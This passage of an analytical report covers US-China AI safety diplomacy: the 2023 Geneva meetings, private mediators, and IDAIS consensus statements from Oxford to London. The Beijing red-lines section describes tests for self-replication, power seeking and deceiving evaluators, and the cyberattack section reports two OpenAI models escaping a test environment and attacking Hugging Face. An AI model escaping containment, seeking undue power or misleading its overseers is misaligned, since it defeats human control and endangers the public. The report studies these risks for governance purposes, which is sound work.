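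Some retellings also introduced errors, such as the headline of Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which implies that Chinese companies attended. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and none of the accounts names a Chinese company that did. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind was briefed on the talks but did not attend. The Western developers were therefore talking to Chinese academics rather than to their Chinese competitors. A Tsinghua professor may know what Chinese researchers worry about and have contacts in government, but cannot promise that ByteDance will run a particular safety test.

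It is also unclear how much governments were involved. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, writes that the White House was aware of the planning. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the organisers briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand, while Firstpost says all three governments gave "support". All these claims come from one anonymous negotiator. The safest reading is that officials knew and did not object. The Chinese embassy in London told the Financial Times that China favours discussion of AI governance and rules based on broad consensus. This is standard policy and neither confirms nor denies a Chinese role in the meetings.

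Participants said they had discussed the technology's risks, including misinformation and threats to social cohesion, as well as investment in safety research, technical cooperation and policy proposals. Salman Shaikh, the firm's founder, said he mainly wanted to stress the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities that countries share as AI spreads. None of the accounts describes a specific proposed test, danger threshold or rule, so there is no evidence that the meetings produced even common wording.

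One attendee claimed that international standards on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) would be impossible without agreement among "this set of actors", and much easier to spread with it. That may be true of the leading developers and governments in general, but it is less convincing about a group that did not include Google DeepMind or, as far as anyone has reported, any Chinese developer.

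The talks also supposedly influenced the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November. The second claim is more plausible because the October meeting took place shortly before the summit. The Security Council met in the same month as the first Geneva meeting, but it is impossible to say which came first without the exact date of the Geneva meeting. Nobody has supported either claim with a document or a named official.

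One negotiator expected further meetings on technical proposals for making AI systems follow the laws and norms of each society. No press reports have confirmed that those meetings took place. The names and seniority of the participants, the agenda and the source of funding are also unknown. Firstpost reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment.

### Why companies might want a mediator

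None of the three companies has explained why it accepted the Shaikh Group's invitation. Shaikh said that his firm "saw an opportunity" to bring the two sides together, which suggests that the initiative was his. The firm's background was not in AI, and its self-description in Motherbase's company directory entry, *The Shaikh Group (TSG)*, mentions neither AI nor China. Shaikh founded the firm in 2015 and runs it from Cyprus, with an estimated 12 employees, according to the directory. Before founding it, he worked for the United Nations on Lebanon and the Middle East peace process, and in the private office of Sheikha Moza of Qatar, according to the Skoll Foundation. He also ran the Brookings Institution's centre in Doha, where his team launched a track-two dialogue on Syria in 2013. He could offer the companies experience in bringing wary parties together discreetly.

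The companies had reason to keep the meetings quiet. In July 2023, the month of the first meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and news that they were discussing AI policy with Chinese state institutions could have embarrassed the companies and the administration. Confidentiality kept the meetings out of the news for about six months, but it made them look worse once they became public, as the word "covertly" in Cohen's headline shows.

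A private meeting also limits government involvement. R. David Edelman, the former American official who took part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings that a UN expert group on cybersecurity, in which he was involved for years, worked much like track two. Participants can therefore explore ideas without commitment in an official setting too. But governments choose the members of such UN groups, so a company that wants its own seat needs another forum.

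Competition law may be another reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sell rival products, and a regulator could treat an agreement between them to delay a model or withhold a feature as collusion, even if they made it for safety. A mediator can set the agenda in advance, keep prices and product plans out of the discussion and stop a conversation that strays into them. This lowers the legal risk but does not remove it. It is unknown whether such concerns played any part in the Geneva meetings.

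The last likely reason is that a researcher at a Chinese state-backed university may find it easier to accept an invitation from a mediator in Switzerland than from an American AI company, especially if the mediator has already spoken to officials in Beijing. If the Chinese government received a briefing before the Geneva meetings, as the anonymous negotiator claimed, the Shaikh Group could give its Chinese guests some reassurance the companies could not give.

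The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which drafted a code of conduct for military AI, offers a similar service and publishes more of its results. According to the centre, its consultation drew on academics and former officials with experience in intelligence, weapons design and law, and included a delegation from Europe and Latin America as well as American and Chinese ones. In December 2025 the centre, which calls itself a "private diplomacy organization" in a vacancy on the job site MyJobMag (2025), was looking for an adviser on advanced AI to build relationships with AI companies, especially in the United States and China, among other duties. At least one established mediator therefore wanted to work with companies on advanced AI, although the vacancy does not show that the companies were interested.

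### Commercial consultancies

The Asia Group and DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group sell political and policy advice to clients, and their partners often comment in the press on relations between the United States and China. There is no public evidence that either firm has arranged private meetings between AI companies and Chinese experts.

George Chen, a partner at The Asia Group, appears here only as a commentator. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he judged the official AI talks of September 2026 a success because both governments had agreed to continue. He thought substantive progress would come only after the two sides had built trust.

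Paul Triolo, a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, also comments on the talks. He spoke to VOA, the American state broadcaster, about the proposed incident channel, through which one government would warn the other of a serious AI incident. He has also taken part in unofficial dialogue, as one of eight American delegates at a track-two meeting on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026). The conveners were the National Committee, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund, not Triolo's firm.

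This was the eighth round of a dialogue that also covers semiconductors and mobile networks. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the Americans. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a regular in the Brookings dialogue, was among the Chinese delegates. Unlike the Geneva participants, this group published what it had agreed:

- The two countries should promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
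- They should start official talks on AI safety, focusing on ways to make their testing methods compatible. The delegates considered this more realistic in the near term than uniform standards.
- They should set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control, with leading AI companies and safety experts, that political disputes between the two governments would not disturb.

The delegates also suggested splitting off a dialogue on AI, which would focus on commercial uses, compatible models and good commercial practice on safety.

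### Who pays, and who can check

The main objection to private intermediaries is that whoever pays can influence who comes and what they discuss. An AI company that finances a meeting on dangerous models could ask the organiser to leave out a critic who wants a pause in development, or to spend the day on misinformation, where a promise would restrict the company little. The participants might then reach a sincere consensus, and outsiders could not know that the most restrictive proposal never came up. Nobody has reported that this happened in Geneva, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

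Defenders of private funding reply that it keeps a dialogue independent of governments. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which private foundations paid for, continued while China had suspended official military talks. But private funding gives only partial independence. The Chinese participants in Geneva came from state-backed institutions, and the organisers reportedly informed three governments in advance. A dialogue that is independent of governments can also still be influenced by a company that wants a favourable result.

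The digital-economy dialogue shows how disclosure helps readers consider whether commercial interests influenced a meeting's recommendations. Its agreement lists the delegates with their employers, although it does not say who paid for the meeting. Five of the eight Americans came from an investment firm, a venture fund, an insurer, a consultancy and a technology trade association, and the Chinese delegation included chip industry executives. The agreement recommends faster export approvals for civilian goods, permits for chips without national security uses and trials of Chinese robots in American factories. Some delegates' employers or clients might well profit from these measures, but the delegates could equally believe, as they argued, that the current restrictions hurt both economies. Readers cannot determine the delegates' motives from the list alone, and commercial interest does not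 obviously explain the proposal on loss of control.

Much less is publicly known about the Shaikh Group, and sources differ even on what kind of organisation it is. The firm's own text in Motherbase's directory calls it a "political consultancy", whereas *Salman Shaikh*, a speaker biography from the Bradford Literature Festival, calls it "a specialised peace-building organisation". The difference matters because a consultancy normally gets its money from clients and a peace-building organisation from donors. Neither description names any funders, and the firm lists confidentiality among its principles.

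A similar problem arises when partners at the two advisory firms speak to journalists. The Straits Times and VOA identify Chen and Triolo by employer but do not say whether either firm advises a company with a stake in the talks. Triolo told VOA that the governments would have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An AI company might prefer a narrower trigger. There is no sign that Triolo was arguing for a client, but readers could judge such comments better if they knew who the firms' clients were.

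An intermediary could name its funders without breaking the Chatham House rule, which does not cover who pays for a meeting. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*, for example, lists two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the non-profit that convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Readers who distrust the funder's views on AI can then take those views into account.

### What has kept the companies away since

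No publicly known meeting in 2025 or 2026 has centred on staff from frontier AI companies the way the Geneva meetings did. At the October 2025 meeting in Beijing, neither delegation included anyone from a frontier AI company. The delegates saw this as a weakness, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published their recommendation that future dialogues include AI companies. Company staff may have attended meetings whose organisers keep the guest list private, so the public record could understate their participation.

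Companies can also adopt similar safety measures without meeting. Singer (2025) observed in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Chinese developers were making safety promises much like those of their Western rivals. He saw an upcoming international AI summit as a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on joint measures. Similar promises are easier to achieve than a joint measure because each company can read the other's text and interpret it for itself.

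By 2026, the biggest obstacle to this dialogue was probably a dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a competitor's. Before the presidents' summit in May, the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. As Fudan University notes, the memorandum also called on government agencies and AI companies to coordinate their defences. An American company helping its government against Chinese developers would have found it awkward to discuss safety methods with them, especially as such discussions can leak technical knowledge.

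The dispute worsened on 8 September, when three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" that they said Beijing probably knew about. China called the accusation groundless. Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in which he called for a slowdown on safety grounds and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Anthropic had sent people to Geneva three years earlier. The essay does not rule out talking to Chinese experts, since governments negotiate arms control with states they fear, but a company that holds this view will be careful about what it shares.

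None of this proves the dispute kept any particular company away. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were already absent in 2023, long before these accusations, and nobody has said why. Commercial rivalry would have discouraged contact even without the dispute. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects companies on both sides to keep "pressing for an advantage" whatever the governments agree.

The companies' absence matters more as the official talks turn to practical arrangements. Triolo pointed out that neither government can warn the other about an incident unless its own AI companies are required to report it. The Straits Times also noted that the proposed incident channel lacks private-sector involvement.

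## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists who attend the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have met five times since October 2023. They published a statement in English and Chinese after each meeting, so outsiders can compare what they asked for in 2023 with what they asked for in 2026. Much less is public about what AI companies and Chinese experts discussed in Geneva.

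### Founders, organisers and money

Four computer scientists started the series. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the Chinese search company Baidu and later founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

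The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit, organises the meetings. It began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Its founders are Fynn Heide, who used to study Chinese AI policy, and Conor McGurk, who had led a team of engineers at Meta. FAR.AI announced the forum's independence in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), although another FAR.AI page dates the separation to the second half of 2024.

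Besides its grants from Open Philanthropy, the forum has received $300,000 for 2025 and $150,000 for 2026 from a second American funder, the Packard Foundation, according to that foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The forum says it takes no money from AI companies, which removes the worry that a company paid to keep a restriction off the agenda. But the forum exists to reduce extreme risks from AI, so it probably would not organise a meeting to debate whether those risks are real.

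The Berggruen Institute, which also helped to fund the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, co-organised the Venice meeting and hosted it in its building there. Its president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the statement, and its co-founder, Gardels (2024), wrote about the meeting in the institute's magazine, Noema. His article, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared the series with the Pugwash Conferences, which he credited with influencing the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements.

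### From discussion to signature

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes how the meetings work. The scientists first discuss the technology and possible rules among themselves. They turn those discussions into a statement, sign it and, at most meetings, present it to officials or executives. At the two-day Beijing meeting, the group settled its text on the first day and met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second.

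The organisers probably arrive with a draft, because two days is very little time for two dozen people to write a text from nothing. Public accounts do not explain who writes the first draft or what happens when a participant objects to a sentence. The organisers also do some groundwork between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua for a seminar on AI safety.

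Participants who object strongly to a "consensus statement" can decline to sign it, so it shows only what the signatories accept. The organisers of the 2025 meeting named Zhou Bowen among its prominent participants, but he is not on the published list of signatories. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting, and may not have signed for a reason unrelated to the statement's content, such as a rule at his laboratory.

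### Oxford: registration, audits and shutdown

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Gardels places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit. The group published its statement on 31 October, just before the summit.

According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability threshold, including modified copies of open-source models. They also asked for independent audits of frontier developers and for governments to monitor large data centres. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.

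Their most drastic proposal would require operators to immediately shut down any AI system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it. A company could do this with a model that runs only on its own servers, but not with one that thousands of people have downloaded. The signatories did not explain how governments might shut down downloaded copies, or specify what the red lines should be.

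The two language versions differ on one important term. The English text calls AI safety a "global public good", while the Chinese text uses a phrase closer to "the common interest of the whole world". Everyone gains from a common interest, but in economics a public good is something everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, which is an argument for joint funding. In Venice a year later, the Chinese text used the standard term for a public good. This is a small but clear example of shared wording. Gardels exaggerated, however, when he presented Venice as the first consensus of this kind.

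Nineteen people signed in Oxford, and four of them worked in mainland China. The signatories included Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Karine Perset, who works on AI at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Nobody signed as an employee of a company that develops frontier AI. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts in Geneva that month.

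### Beijing: five red lines and how to test them

On 10 and 11 March 2024 the scientists met in Beijing and decided what the red lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five, and the signatories described the list as incomplete. They defined no tests and asked researchers to develop them before there was a real risk of a system crossing a line. The tests below are examples of what researchers might develop.

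**Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy itself, or create a system at least as capable, unless a human explicitly approves and helps. A tester could put a model on a sealed network with its own files and a spare server, and see whether it can start a working copy. To test self-improvement, the tester could ask the model to train a better one and count how often a human has to step in. The rule covers ability, so a model that could copy itself but never tries would still break it. Taken literally, the rule might forbid many openly published models, since copying files and starting programs are routine tasks for an AI agent.

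**Power seeking.** No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly. This rule covers a system's actions, regardless of its capabilities. A tester could set an office task that the model can finish with its existing access, leave an administrator's password in a file, and record how often the model uses the password. "Unduly" is hard to judge because agents often need extra permissions for legitimate work. Two laboratories could watch the same behaviour and disagree about whether it broke the rule.

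**Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Testers can measure this with a controlled study in which one group of volunteers uses the internet and another uses the internet plus the model. Both groups attempt a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon, and the testers compare the results. Regulators would still have to decide how large a difference counts as substantial, and success at the harmless task may not predict success with a real pathogen.

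**Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able, on its own, to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The obvious test uses a replica of a company's network. The tester gives the model a target but no further help, then estimates what the same attack would have cost a real company. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a confined testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). Whether the attack crossed the line depends on how much damage counts as serious, which the signatories never specified.

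**Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other red lines. A tester could give a model a reason to hide a dangerous skill, for instance by telling it that a high score will delay its release, and compare its score with that of a version trained to do its best. The tester could also check whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. But a model that deceives well enough will also pass these tests, so passing them is weaker evidence than passing tests for the other red lines.

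Under the signatories' plan, developers would have to show through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would not cross a red line. Governments would register large models and training runs. A country would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. The proposal is aggressive because the United States and China would both have to let outsiders judge their laws and accept a trade penalty if those laws fell short.

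Toby Ord of Oxford University, a signatory, found "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024). The Chinese side was much larger than at the Oxford meeting and made up about half of the two dozen or so signatories. It included Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua. Zhang Peng, head of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed.

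No employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed in Beijing. Chinese developers met Western academics there, whereas in Geneva Western developers had met Chinese academics. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, joined the series at this meeting, probably remotely, since Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 as apparently his first visit to China.

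### Venice: institutions to enforce the lines

The third meeting took place in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, and the organisers announced the result on 16 September in IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed institutions that could prevent what the scientists had already said AI systems must not do.

Their first proposal was for emergency preparedness. Each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents at home, and these authorities would meet in an international body to agree on model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a planned response. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and began copying itself onto servers in another, the first country's authority would know whom to call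 and what information to pass on, and both would have a plan for shutting the copies down.

The safety assurance framework would govern what a developer must do before and after releasing a model. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds below the red lines. A model that stayed under these thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model crossed them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Independent auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records. A state could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks would test whether the assumptions in the safety case still held and shut the model down if it operated outside its intended setting.

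The framework borrows the safety case from engineering fields such as aviation, but a safety case for AI is harder to write. The signatories said that the science needed to control very advanced systems did not yet exist. If so, an honest developer might be unable to produce a convincing safety case, and the framework would work as a ban until that science existed. Some signatories may have wanted that, though this is not explicit in the statement.

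Finally, they asked governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research on AI safety and on verification, meaning ways to check whether a developer, and perhaps eventually another state, did what it declared, without exposing its secrets. Auditors could inspect a company, software could keep a tamper-resistant record of what its engineers did, and mechanisms built into AI chips could confirm how the company used them. Colin Kahl of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue doubts that governments could verify limits on military AI. The Venice group argued for funding the development of verification methods early, because reliable verification had helped hostile states reach agreements before, but it did not claim that the methods already existed.

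Two versions of the text are in circulation, and the archived copy of the official text is evidently a revision of the one Gardels printed. Gardels's version calls for research funding that would eventually amount to a third of AI research and development, as the Oxford and Beijing statements do, while the archived copy calls only for "a significant fraction". For the safety case, Gardels's version requires developers to show transparently that the probability of harm is low. The archived copy is stricter and requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community.

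The Venice signatories had more political experience. They included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment. Ong Chen Hui, an official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee on AI standards, also signed. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the first employee of a leading Western developer to sign. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, signed too, but Li Hang of ByteDance, who had signed before, did not.

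### Shanghai: deception as a present problem

In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai, just before the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the meeting. As Concordia AI noted, much of the group's statement repeated earlier ones. The most important change was that the signatories now said some existing systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' attempts to control them, and gave examples. Earlier statements had described the danger mainly as a future one.

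They asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards. The Shanghai red lines would be easier to monitor than the Beijing list because they would cover what an AI system does, whereas the Beijing list mostly covered what it is able to do. A regulator can search a company's logs for an unauthorised copy of a model, but needs a good test to find out whether a model could make one. The disadvantage is that a violation shows up only after the system has done something dangerous.

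Two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), Wei Kai and Hu Naying, were among the 32 signatories. CAICT is a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy, writes standards and collects safety commitments from Chinese companies, so its staff are closer to regulation than most professors. Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, also signed, as did Bowman and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. Zeng Yi and the leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who had signed in both Beijing and Venice, did not sign. Neither did anyone from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that had attracted the most attention abroad that year.

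### London: attacks by people outside government

The fifth meeting, co-hosted by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. All four founders signed the London Declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), which names no other signatories in its text.

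Tsinghua University also published the full declaration in both languages, in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The declaration is much narrower than its predecessors, concentrating on non-state actors, from terrorist groups to individuals, who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The scientists said that the United States and China in particular have a responsibility to coordinate.

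They also forecast that, if trends continued, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states "within the next year", so by about April 2027. The July attack on Hugging Face makes the underlying claim about what frontier models can do more credible. It does not confirm the forecast, because the models belonged to a leading developer and nobody outside it had directed them.

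The most demanding proposal on cyberattacks is that governments and developers agree on capability thresholds for releasing models and write them into a "legal compact", since the signatories no longer thought voluntary promises were enough. A model above the threshold would be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay it. During the delay, the developer would give vetted defenders early access so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer cannot withdraw them after release.

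The declaration also covers what happens after release. Developers would verify users' identities before giving them the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and governments would share signs of AI-enabled attacks with one another and with companies. The scientists welcomed cooperation with Interpol. For the longer term, they wanted public money to replace old software and to prove mathematically that critical code works as intended.

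The biological part is more tentative about timing but goes into as much detail. The signatories cited controlled studies in which AI helped people write virology protocols substantially better than the internet alone did. By mid-2025, they added, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. Their main proposals were:

- Developers of open-weight models should remove the most dangerous biological material from the training data, because users can strip out safeguards added later. The signatories thought this would slow the spread of the knowledge without stopping it.
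- Governments should get early access to test potentially dangerous models, under graded oversight like the safety levels that laboratories use for pathogens.
- Companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order should have to screen those orders for dangerous sequences, under rules that countries coordinate.
- States should invest in detecting and containing outbreaks, especially in regions with weak defences, without advancing offensive research along the way.

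The declaration does not include the phrase "red line" or the idea of closing markets to countries with weak rules. The signatories mention loss of control only as a later risk, and say the cyber threat should serve as a warning of it. They call for each leading country to build its own capacity to test models, but propose no way to check whether another country's tests are honest.

Narrowing the text this way is defensible because Washington and Beijing both fear terrorists and criminals with better tools, and neither has to admit wrongdoing to cooperate against them. But the narrower text leaves out attacks by states, which each government accuses the other of, and postpones the problem of loss of control that brought many of these scientists together.

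The English and Chinese versions also differ in several places. In the English text, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese text gives the figures as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translation mistake.

A difference in the definition of non-state actors could matter more. The English definition includes criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that mean to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. If a ministry secretly hired a criminal gang to break into a foreign hospital, the gang would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. If negotiators copied these definitions into an agreement, the two governments could disagree about whether it applied to the kind of case that causes the most suspicion between them.

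### Where the wording went

The clearest reuse of IDAIS language comes from IDAIS's own Venice meeting, where the signatories referred to the Beijing red lines by name and asked developers to prove that their models would not cross them. Outside the series, the evidence of reuse is mostly similar wording and the involvement of the same people, which is weaker than a citation.

The closest match is a risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, autonomous AI research and strategic deception. These correspond to four of the five Beijing red lines. The laboratory then tested 18 models against the framework's red lines and indicators. Two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia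 AI, signed the Shanghai statement, also in July 2025.

The dialogues may have influenced the framework, but Concordia AI does not mention this when describing it, and the ideas could have come from elsewhere. Zhou Bowen proposed yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024. He could have taken the idea of red lines from the Beijing meeting four months earlier, but the Venice group did not publish its early-warning thresholds until two months after his proposal. Western developers had also been using capability thresholds in their own policies, and the Venice signatories said they were building on those.

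The series is harder to connect with Chinese official statements about human control. In a 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, China's ambassador Zhang Jun said that people must be able to press the "stop button" at critical moments. He apparently spoke at the Council's July meeting on AI, three months before the Oxford meeting. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, quotes the speech.

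In July 2025, a day after the Shanghai meeting ended, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference that humans should always control AI. But Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of his speech a year earlier. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued in the summer after the Beijing red lines, also uses the more general terms safety, reliability and "controllability".

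A governance plan released at the 2025 conference is closer to the Venice proposals. It includes emergency response, a global system for sharing information about threats, and mutually recognised safety tests. But it also reflects long-standing Chinese positions, such as support for a central UN role. Concordia AI could not identify the government bodies that would carry out the plan or a mechanism for doing so.

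The 2026 conference produced another near match. According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the chair warned that advances in frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure, a point the London group had made three months earlier. But by then Chinese officials had other reasons to worry about hacking. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, the news agency AFP attributes Beijing's growing concern to the hacking ability of the newest models, and Tse also cites recent incidents and the fast pace of AI development.

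Ideas also came into the series from outside. The London signatories warned that AI was "lowering the floor" for who can cause harm and "raising the ceiling" on how much. NTI's *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025), a statement on AI and biology from the previous July, had already used the image of a rising ceiling. Bengio signed that statement too, so he or another participant may have brought the phrase to London.

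Some members of the group help to write other international texts, which makes it difficult to say who influenced whom. SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025) lists Heide as a contributor to a Singapore exchange on AI safety research in April 2025. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers verification and the assessment of loss-of-control risks. Both are IDAIS subjects, but most researchers in the field would also have included them.

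Several public appeals also resemble the statements. CGTN's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for international red lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that outsiders could verify. The Shanghai group had asked for verifiable red lines two months earlier, without a deadline.

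In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 organisations in a letter on cyber defence. Like the London group, the signatories asked governments to share intelligence and developers to provide responsible access to their models. The London group also wanted a legal compact and delayed releases, but the Korea Times does not mention either proposal in its coverage of the letter.

### Whether the signatories can persuade anyone else

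A sceptic could object that IDAIS gathers scientists who already worry about AI and then reports their agreement, and the lists of signatories support part of this objection. Yao, Bengio and Russell have signed all five statements, so repeated agreement partly means that the same people have not changed their minds. Some signatories also work for the organisers. The 31 people on the published Venice list include four Safe AI Forum staff, the head of FAR.AI and the head of the Berggruen Institute.

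Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of the statements from the first four meetings. Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed two, but he was not its chief executive and could not commit the company. Chinese developers were better represented, because Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. He had real power over a frontier developer, though his signature did not by itself change Zhipu's rules. Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo of StepFun signed one statement each, but company staff are a small minority on all four lists of signatories.

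Prominent sceptics are also missing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not on any of the first four lists. He has argued that the security incidents of 2026 mainly reflect engineering failures and do not show an existential risk, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

The open letter that article describes, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026), suggests one way to reach more people. It argues that stronger containment is justified whether the incidents are interpreted as failures of AI alignment or as careless security. Its 420 signatories, many of them security researchers, come from 34 countries. The letter calls for an international body to set containment standards and record failures, much as the Venice group had proposed incident reporting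 through a body of national authorities. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but LeCun still did not.

Defenders of IDAIS can answer that the Chinese signatories matter more for the people they can talk to than for their opinions, and there is decent evidence that they have this access. In Beijing and Shanghai the scientists presented their statements to senior officials and company executives, and the organisers say officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. Around the Shanghai meeting, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Yao and Xue Lan also spoke at a session of the China AI Safety and Development Association, where an official from the state planning commission confirmed that the association had government support.

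It is much less clear what the officials did with the advice. The only account of their enthusiasm in Beijing comes from the organisers, and hosts often sound enthusiastic out of politeness. The official summaries of Hinton's meetings in Shanghai mention safety but not which risks he raised. Chinese participants could also be telling foreigners what their government already finds acceptable. If so, their signatures help show Beijing's position but aren't evidence that the participants changed it.

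China's leaders can also hear about these risks from people outside the series. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later Zheng, who had signed none of the IDAIS statements, warned publicly that humans could become unable to predict or control AI systems that direct their own training.

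## Concordia AI and safety practice among Chinese developers

Concordia AI works closer to the developers than the scientists who sign the IDAIS statements, who cannot make a company test its models or delay a release. It co-wrote the Chinese framework that resembles the Beijing red lines and publishes risk scores for Chinese and Western models, and its founder sits on the safety committee of a Chinese industry alliance. Since 2024, Chinese companies have made safety promises much like those of their Western competitors, but they have published far less about how they keep them.

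### The organisation, its money and its connections

Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise, which usually means an organisation that pursues a public purpose and earns at least part of its income. It has offices in Beijing and Singapore. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved into AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025).

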